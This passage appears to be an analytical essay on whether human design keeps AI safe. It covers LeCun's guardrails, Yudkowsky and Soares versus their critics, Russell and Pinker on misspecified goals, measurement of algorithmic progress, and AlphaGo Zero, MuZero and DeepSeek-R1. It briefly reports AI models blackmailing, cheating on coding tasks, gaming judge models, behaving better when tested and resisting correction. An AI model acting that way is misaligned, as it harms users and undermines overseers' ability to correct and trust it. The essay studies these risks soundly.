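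sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

choose a₀ … aₙ₋₁ to minimise T(sₙ) + Σ G(sₜ)

T measures how far the final state falls short of the task. G is the guardrail, a cost that becomes very large in any state that breaks a safety rule. One of LeCun's examples of such a rule, quoted by Crest Africa, is "don't run people over". G applies to every plan, so the protection doesn't depend on the system having learned good habits. LeCun compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

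LeCun does not think today's leading models have this protection. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning", and said that language models rely on fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples. At a lecture in April 2026, he warned that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). His views therefore give little support to the check claim as it applies to the models people now use.

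LeCun's proposal also has a gap, because people write the guardrail G but training produces the states that G has to evaluate. A rule against running people over works only if the state s reliably represents a person in the road. LeCun's preferred world models leave out details that are irrelevant or hard to predict, and a guardrail can't respond to a detail that is missing. An earlier paper of his suggests hard-wiring basic drives, including one that rewards the system for perceiving joy in nearby humans. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes that passage, and the claim in its title is fair. Nobody has a formula for human joy, and a system that learned to recognise it from examples would again depend on training.

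### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares deny that people design these systems at all. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". Its online supplement explains in *Why does gradient descent matter?* that engineers write ordinary, readable code, but that code adjusts the weights, and the AI is the weights. When engineers want a new ability, an optimiser makes billions of small changes until it finds something that mostly works. Yudkowsky and Soares think that experts who say they understand AI often mean that they understand the process of growing it.

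*"Obvious" Insights Take Time* doesn't belittle the engineering. It says that ideas that look simple in retrospect can take decades to find. It accepts much of what the capability claim says about the past but rejects the check claim.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* says that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Nobody can do this for a large trained model, although interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside networks represent, have made a start. Knowing how training updates each weight is understanding at the wrong level, like answering a question about how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds with a lecture on quantum fields.

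The view that trained systems are not designed has support within the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that generative AI is grown more than built, and compares it to a plant or a bacterial colony. He says developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges. *The Opacity of Descent* similarly describes how researchers design architectures and objectives from ideas they can articulate, but understand what training has found only afterwards. However, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament, in a statement LeCun signed, that recent advances had resolved the problem. Another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later called that claim "clearly incorrect".

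People may have little understanding of why even the parts they choose work. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of SwiGLU, a small component of modern language models that researchers found by a kind of blind trial and error. The paper that introduced it offered no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence".

### What a comparison of sizes can show

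People type very little of a model, as a calculation with invented round numbers shows. Suppose the training program has 10,000 lines of 40 characters, at one byte per character, and the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. The program would take up 400 kilobytes and the weights 2 terabytes, which is five million times as much.

Code: 10,000 × 40 bytes = 400 kilobytes

Weights: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

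Ratio: (2 × 10¹²) / (4 × 10⁵) = 5,000,000

The weights take up five million times as much space as the code that produced them, but this ratio doesn't measure how much of the system people control. A one-line program can fill two terabytes with zeros, and its author knows every digit of the result. *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that compiled software also consists of numbers that people can't read, yet nobody says that engineers grew it. The essay treats learning as a compiler whose source is data. It accepts that nobody will ever write the weights by hand, but argues that this doesn't make them impossible to understand.

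The calculation also leaves out the training text, most of which people wrote. LeCun puts this text at about 90 terabytes for a typical language model, 45 times the size of the weights in this example. A better measure of control than the number of bytes is whether developers can predict how changing the code, the data or the feedback will change the system's behaviour.

### Human writing, chosen feedback and missing evidence

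One answer to Yudkowsky and Soares relies on the human text that models are trained on. A model that predicts what people write about promises, cruelty or floods has to learn the concepts involved. Developers can then ask for honesty without defining it, and they wouldn't have to tell a model in charge of a dam that the people downstream don't want to drown.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* An actress learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They argue that a model could likewise learn to produce kind words without any kindness behind them. The analogy shows that having a concept differs from having a motive. It is less useful for working out what a model's motives are, because the actress had a sober character before she entered the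 bar. A network starts from random numbers, so anything behind its performance also came from training.

Developers choose much of that training, including the feedback. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this gives developers far more control than the book allows, because "you do get what you train for." They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They focus on the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection could shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, but gradient descent (the weight-adjusting procedure used in training) acts on every weight directly. They compare gradient descent to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn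 it too.

Direct access to the weights makes training more precise than evolution. But training adjusts the weights to improve a score on the training examples, and many sets of weights could score equally well on those examples and still behave differently on other inputs. The child in the comparison also has a human brain, which already limits how she is likely to generalise. The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data, which it calls "intentional design". This would bring training closer to what Pinker describes, but it would be largely unnecessary if ordinary training already worked that way.

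Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the book offers almost no empirical support. Its central chapter on misaligned goals relies on a dialogue between fictional aliens and stories about an imaginary company. They say nobody can test the theory if it predicts nothing about AI until it is superintelligent. The supplement does list six kinds of incident, including blackmail by one model, cheating on coding tasks by another, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they are no evidence of alien drives. They add that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems it observed.

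Yudkowsky and Soares think patching will stop working once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, so engineers must get everything right before then. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AIs that can resist correction and AIs that can't. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range where people can still correct mistakes.

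Readers of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a logical argument can be sound without data, particularly about behaviour that would appear only in very capable systems. One also thought the word "alien" was irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as disastrous. That second objection is strong, because a model that blackmails someone for human reasons has still done something its developers didn't want. The human explanation also fits badly with Pinker's and LeCun's argument that AI would lack such drives because it never evolved. If models can absorb these drives from the writing of people who did evolve, they can acquire them without anyone installing them.

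Critics can fairly object that a confident forecast of extinction lacks evidence. But the claim that human design acts as a check on AI also needs evidence, and the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows only that patching works for faults that people notice and survive.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AI to end up with the wrong values, though he assumed then that people would craft it by hand. Training therefore can't be the original source of his worry. His defenders reply that training adds a second problem. A careful designer might have learned to keep a system's goals stable as it improved itself, but nobody can set a trained system's goals directly. On either reading, Yudkowsky never thought that human design was enough to make AI safe.

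### Russell and Pinker on saying what we want

Even a developer with perfect control over training would have to know what to ask for. Pinker discussed this with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Russell thinks engineers keep bridges standing by discussing failures openly. He compared refusing to do so to the Chernobyl Communist Party committee's continued insistence that nothing was wrong.

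Pinker argued that no sensible machine has a single goal. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because several goals weighed together still produce one ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case,

score(future) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g measures one goal and each w is its weight in the total. A list with a thousand terms may omit a million others. Nobody includes the colour of the sky in a list of human values, Russell said, but plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

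He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme. For example, a system might divide water between farms, which count towards its score, and a wetland, which doesn't. Any water the wetland receives lowers the score, so the highest-scoring plan gives it none. Adding the wetland to the list would protect it, but not anything else that people forgot to include.

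Russell also doubted that testing would reveal such omissions. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. A mathematical proof that the circuit met its specification would have caught it. To test an AI that acts in the world, engineers would need to simulate the world and all the ways the system might use it.

Pinker agreed that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control, and that a powerful machine with one crude goal would be dangerous. He didn't believe anyone would build one and put it in charge. His best reply was that the complexity that makes testing inadequate would hamper the machine too, since it would also have to learn about a chaotic world through slow experiments. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine could foresee everything, but testers have to find every serious failure,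 because missing even one can cause harm.

Russell is right that adding goals doesn't remove the problem of omissions. His argument fits best where engineers write down an objective and a machine maximises it, which he called the standard model of AI. Developers of language models convey many of their wishes through text, examples and ratings, so a model may still learn a preference that nobody listed. Pinker's point about understanding requests in context has also held up well. It remains uncertain whether a model that understands a preference will act on it in situations its training didn't cover.

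Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. His remedy is a machine built to account for its uncertainty about what people want. He conceded that such a machine might still fail, for example by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

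A chatbot's politeness does not settle whether it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained it until it talked that way, while Barnett and colleagues liken suspicion of a polite chatbot to wondering whether a colleague's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Whether a failure looks human or alien also reveals little. It is more useful to look at how well people foresee and correct what their systems do.

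| What to observe | Expected if human design is an effective check | Expected if developers only grow the system |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts, written before training, of behaviour in new situations | Mostly correct, including about faults | Often wrong, with explanations found afterwards |
| A fault after developers train against it | Disappears in untested situations too | Returns in another form, or only where nobody tested |
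| Where serious faults first come to light | In the developer's own tests | In use, or through outsiders |
| Behaviour when a system can tell that people are testing it | The same as at other times | Better than at other times |
| Safety methods that worked on weaker models | Keep working on stronger ones | Fail without much warning |
| Built-in guardrails in unfamiliar surroundings | Hold, because the system still recognises what they refer to | Fail when its learned description of the world is wrong |

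These observations could count more heavily against Pinker and Brooks than against Yudkowsky and Soares. Pinker and Brooks expect ordinary engineering to catch faults in time, so a poor record would be direct evidence against them. A good record would weaken the case that developers can't shape the systems they grow, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only when a system is too powerful to correct, and tests on weaker systems can't rule that out.

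## What the history of AI progress shows about human ideas and computing power

Over seventy years of AI progress, human ideas and computing power have grown together. The capability claim at least fits the past if that progress came mainly from human ideas. If it came mainly from bigger computers, human design mattered less than designers tend to think. Nobody can rerun the history with one of the two held fixed, so any estimate of how much each contributed is an inference.

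### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes that general methods that can use more and more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a wide margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed can improve a system only by building in knowledge of the problem, which works over the length of a typical project. But far more computation becomes available soon afterward, and a simpler method that can use it then overtakes the one that relies on built-in knowledge.

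Sutton has four main cases:

- Chess. Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit the special structure of the game, and they watched with dismay.
- Go. Researchers spent years looking for ways to avoid search by using human understanding of the game. About twenty years after the chess result, search and learning from self-play won there too.
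- Speech recognition. In the 1970s some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did more computation beat them, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
- Computer vision. Engineers once wrote detectors for edges and shapes by hand. Networks that learn their own detectors replaced them.

Machine translation followed the same course from 2014, when neural networks began to overtake elaborate hand-designed systems within a few years.

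These cases are strong evidence against building in knowledge of the subject matter, and Cyc's fate fits the pattern. They are much weaker evidence against human ideas in general because, as Byrnes pointed out, people invented the winning methods. Sutton's essay also covers only successes, so it leaves out the many general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) describe the winning methods in AI as pairs of advances, each joining a new method to new data. The image network AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Large transformers needed text gathered from the web. Training on human preferences needed people to write and label examples, and today's reasoning models needed collections of problems with checkable answers. Each success took researchers a great deal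 of effort, including work on approaches that failed. Weston and Foerster want people to stay involved in AI research, so this history suits their case, but it is hard to dispute.

So the bitter lesson changes what people design without removing the need for human design. People stopped building knowledge of chess or vowels into systems and worked instead on architectures, learning rules and objectives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes current practice similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that modern AI may look like a diverse set of techniques for specific abilities, but that these techniques mostly harness intelligence produced by a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. That counts against the separate-discovery premise, but it leaves open how many human ideas the simple process needs.

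### Pricing an idea in computing power

To count ideas and computing power in the same unit, researchers hold performance fixed and ask how much less computation a later method needs to reach it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift in a curve. Plot ability against the computation used in training, and better software moves the whole curve to the left. For a given level of performance P,

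efficiency gain = (computation the old method needs to reach P) / (computation the new method needs to reach P)

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. From the way its 2025 models improved with size, the company works out that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The efficiency gain is

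10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

The calculation settles the matter only if an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every size, and many don't. Davidson's example is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text. It might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. An idea like this appears to improve every year simply because more computing power is available.

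Davidson therefore suggests a second measurement. Train the 2026 algorithms with only the 2025 amount of computation, and ask what the old algorithms would have needed to match that smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is 2.5 instead of 3.3. The company's total improvement, equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation under the old algorithms, then splits into three factors:

10 ≈ 3 (more computation) × 2.5 (better algorithms at the old size) × 1.33 (the same algorithms working better at the new size)

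The last factor can't be credited to ideas or computing power alone, because it required both the new algorithms and the extra computation. Anyone who reports a single percentage for "ideas" has had to decide how to count it.

### How fast the algorithms have improved

A measurement over several years also needs a stable yardstick for performance, and individual tests don't last long enough. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score zero, or a good model from an excellent one if both score full marks. Models pass through the useful middle range quickly. The technical paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, solves this by placing models and tests on one scale. In outline,

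expected score of model m on test b = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score about one half. Two models that were never given the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with both.

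Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A level of ability that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ a year later. After three years, it would take about 216 (6³) times fewer operations than it did originally.

Other estimates differ a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier paper, also by Ho and colleagues, that found about threefold progress a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The post's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which also counts post-training, gives between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far. One reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of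 computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient by comparison. The objection seems right about the pace of new ideas, though the higher figure may still describe how quickly a latecomer can copy last year's abilities.

### A few changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had made AI algorithms more efficient. Earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers ran small training experiments with and without well-known innovations from that period, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. A survey of other published improvements added less than another factor of ten, for a total of under 100-fold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

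Gundlach and colleagues found much of the gains when they compared architectures at different sizes. Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one piece of text at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer can look back at all the earlier text directly, and it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations at once. They found that its advantage over the LSTM widens as computation increases. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for most of the gains they could explain. The benefits of many of the other innovations grew little with computation.

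*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their work, also singles out a better formula for dividing computation between a bigger network and more training text. Developers followed a faulty rule until 2022, and correcting it saved a lot of computation.

The transformer complicates both sides of the argument over Sutton's essay. It was the most valuable human idea of the period, and its value came mainly from its ability to use more computation, as Sutton would predict. But adding computation to LSTMs would have improved results much less. The transformer also combined several human ideas, including attention, which researchers had introduced about three years earlier for machine translation.

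Gundlach and colleagues also imply that progress in small models has been far slower than the headline figures suggest. Experiments on small networks need little compute, so an automated search for ideas could run many of them. But they could easily rank a transformer-like idea too low, because its main benefit appears only in large training runs.

### The small-model speed contest

A public contest to train a small language model in the least time shows more closely how improvements accumulate. The model resembles GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Entrants must reach a fixed score at predicting unseen text, using one machine with eight chips. Like the efficiency calculations, the contest holds performance fixed, but it measures training time in minutes, so faster code counts as well as better learning.

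The starting time in 2024 was about 45 minutes, and by early 2025 entrants had cut it to about 3. One account of this 15-fold speedup counts 21 separate innovations. They touched almost every part of the system: the rule for updating weights, the attention mechanism, the representation of words, the precision of the arithmetic, various settings and even the version of the underlying software. If each had contributed equally, the average improvement x would satisfy

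(1 + x)²¹ = 15, so x = 15^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 0.14

Each innovation therefore needed to make training only about 14% faster. The gains multiply because each one speeds up a system that earlier ones have already improved. If the 21 gains had added up instead, the total speedup would have been less than fourfold.

The contest fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small innovations, but the transformer fits it rather badly. Both patterns are real, and which one appears depends partly on what is measured. A contest at a fixed small size can't measure whether an idea works better at a large one. It also starts from a transformer, so the baseline already includes the biggest idea.

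The capability claim depends more on the type of work involved than on the number of innovations. Trying a different setting and timing the result doesn't obviously require a person. The contest has a clear score and a run takes minutes, so an automated search wouldn't face the slow feedback that Byrnes thought would defeat it. Frontier research less reliably offers a clear score or fast feedback.

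### What drove the gains from 2023 to 2026

Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their leading models, so outsiders have had to guess. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed some of this information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

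*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply there notes that "most" means the very largest models could have used more. Even so, if a company can advance the frontier with runs of this size, the size of the final run can't be what distinguishes its latest models.

Kaplan also published figures that separate two stages of training. Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability score combines many tests of the finished model. Faisal (2026) presents the comparison in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and warns that one company's losses can't be compared with the other's because each measures loss on its own data.

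| Model | Company | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | about 0.279 | about 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | about 0.279 | about 140 |

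GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text before post-training, yet their final scores are 22 points apart. The difference came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason through problems. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored lower than o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses OpenAI's own data to likewise attribute almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

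Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a very productive idea, but the gain can't be credited to the idea alone. The method also uses a lot of computation, and somebody has to build the problems. The table shows that the gain did not come from better text prediction, but it doesn't show how far the same method would have gone with much less computation.

Pre-training then appeared to speed up as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pre-training loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change in slope may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that but doesn't rule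 it out. If the change is real, larger runs, cleaner data, better algorithms or help from AI could each have caused it, and the curve alone doesn't show which did.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run. A company might train a model with modest computation because it had already used a great deal to find out how.

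### Who had the ideas

Researchers measure "algorithmic progress" as the improvement that remains after they subtract the effect of growth in training computation. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, and neither measure separates the sources of the improvement. Algorithmic progress may include a new architecture, better data, the correction of an old mistake or many small adjustments, so a sixfold annual gain doesn't show who or what found the improvements.

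For most of the record this hardly mattered, since people made nearly all of the design choices. It matters now that AI models write much of the leading companies' code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below half. He uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

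software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI assistance quadruples the effective amount of labour. With the same computing power, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress speeds up fourfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to buy them more computing power, so an estimate that ignores the purchase overstates AI's contribution. His exponents are assumptions, but he says that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. Under almost any exponents, progress requires both researchers to think of experiments worth running and computing power to find out which of their ideas work.

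The equation also adds human and AI labour together, so it could fit a laboratory full of people or one with nobody in it.

People also disagree about what caused recent speedups in AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each went through a single, roughly twofold speedup in capability scores. OpenAI's came in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Many people credit the second speedup to coding agents, but nobody proposed that explanation for the first because agents were then too weak. The thread suggests that the second speedup may have come from the same change in training method, which reached Anthropic about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, also links faster progress to reasoning models, on three of the four measures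 it examined. These capability trends can't show which explanation is right. Records of who proposed and tested each change might, but the companies keep those records internally.

Faster engineering can produce a much smaller speedup in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. These are one person's rough estimates from earlier in 2026, and the speedup has probably grown since.

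The capability claim needs stronger evidence than the fact that people came up with the ideas behind past AI progress. Until very recently, only people could have done so, and they would have invented the transformer even if machines could eventually do all of this work.

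## Experiments that removed human knowledge from learning systems

Experiments can test whether machines could have worked without people's ideas, which history can't show. Researchers remove one human contribution from a learning system, retrain it and compare the results. Since the mid-2010s they have removed human examples, human-written learning rules and human-chosen architectures. The scores mean little unless we know what people still supplied.

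### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it hand-made descriptions of a position's important features.

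In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and returns two things: p, the probability of choosing each move, and v, a prediction of who will win. The program trains by self-play:

1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are random too.
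2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores 1,600 possible continuations. It uses p to choose which moves to examine and v to judge the positions they lead to. The search returns an improved set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules of Go determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
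5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The quantity that training lowers in step 4 is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖w‖²

where a stands for each possible move. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's moves and the search's, and the third keeps the weights w small. The loop works because the search plays better than the network that guides it, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate.

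After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The 100–0 result exaggerates the effect of removing human games, because the designers had also improved the architecture. Silver and colleagues measured two of those improvements separately, and each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. They also ran a cleaner comparison, training a network with the same architecture to predict human moves. That network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within 24 hours. This proves that a program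 can become superhuman at Go without human examples, but not that such examples do harm, since the comparison network only imitated people and never went on to self-play.

The program rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some for new variations. It did not learn about "ladders" until late in training, although human beginners learn this kind of capture almost immediately.

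Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that people still supplied. The program had the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score games. Its input was arranged in the shape of the board, and people built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position gives an equivalent one. People also chose the architecture, which came from image recognition, and wrote the learning rule and the tree search, though an automatic procedure tuned the search's settings.

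### Marcus's objection and MuZero

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started from a blank slate. He treats thinking as a product of built-in algorithms, built-in knowledge, built-in ways of representing the world, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of the first three. Its designers built in the tree search and the network's convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board, rather than leaving them to be learned through self-play. For AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, the designers left out rotations and reflections in chess, where they would have been misleading. Marcus saw AlphaGo Zero as an illustration of "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

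Marcus also thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of this knowledge. He expected a system that played both board games and Atari games to need more built-in machinery than systems built for only one of them had used.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, tested both expectations. AlphaZero's search had used a perfect simulator of the rules to work out which position would follow each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three learned functions:

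s₀ = h(what the program observes)

(r, next s) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s. The function g predicts how an action a would change that list and what reward r would follow, and f predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. Training requires these predictions to be accurate but doesn't require s to resemble the board, so the program can plan with an internal description that no person could read. A guardrail of the kind LeCun proposes would have to work from such a description.

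MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation per position. The same method set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system on 42 of them. So Marcus was wrong about the rules, and one general method worked for both board games and Atari games.

He was right about the tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero without search on the game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. MuZero also kept more human knowledge than its headline result suggests. It still received the legal moves in the current position and the winner of each game from the real game. For chess, the designers gave it the last 100 positions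 instead of 8 so that it could predict draws correctly, which required knowing how chess games are drawn.

Marcus established that people had built this structure into the programs, but not that only people could have found it. The searches for learning rules and architectures described below address that question.

### Reward from checkable answers

Self-play suits Go because the rules determine a winner at the end of every game. Similarly, in mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether a final answer is right. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such checks to train the language model R1-Zero to reason, without showing it human examples of reasoning at that stage.

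For each question, the model writes 16 responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format, but none for the quality of its reasoning. The learning rule then compares each response with the rest of the group:

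Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and responses with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no difference in format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

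R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its responses also became longer, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. It began checking its work and trying alternatives, although nobody had written examples to teach it these habits.

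But DeepSeek removed human demonstrations from only one stage of training. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including human reasoning, so Marcus's objection applies here too. Self-play in Go can start from a random network because a game between two random players still produces a winner. A language model with random weights would write gibberish, fail all 16 attempts at every question, and never get a useful training signal.

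People also supplied questions with known answers. The training run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the collection about 1.6 times, which implies roughly 200,000 questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the source of this data is unknown. DeepSeek's engineers chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning because, in large-scale training, they had seen models earn high scores from such judges without doing the task properly.

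DeepSeek then restored some human input, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, it collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate. This matters for the claim about checking, because a reward for correct answers doesn't train a model to keep its reasoning readable, and a developer has to accept a small loss of performance to make it readable.

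### A model that sets its own problems

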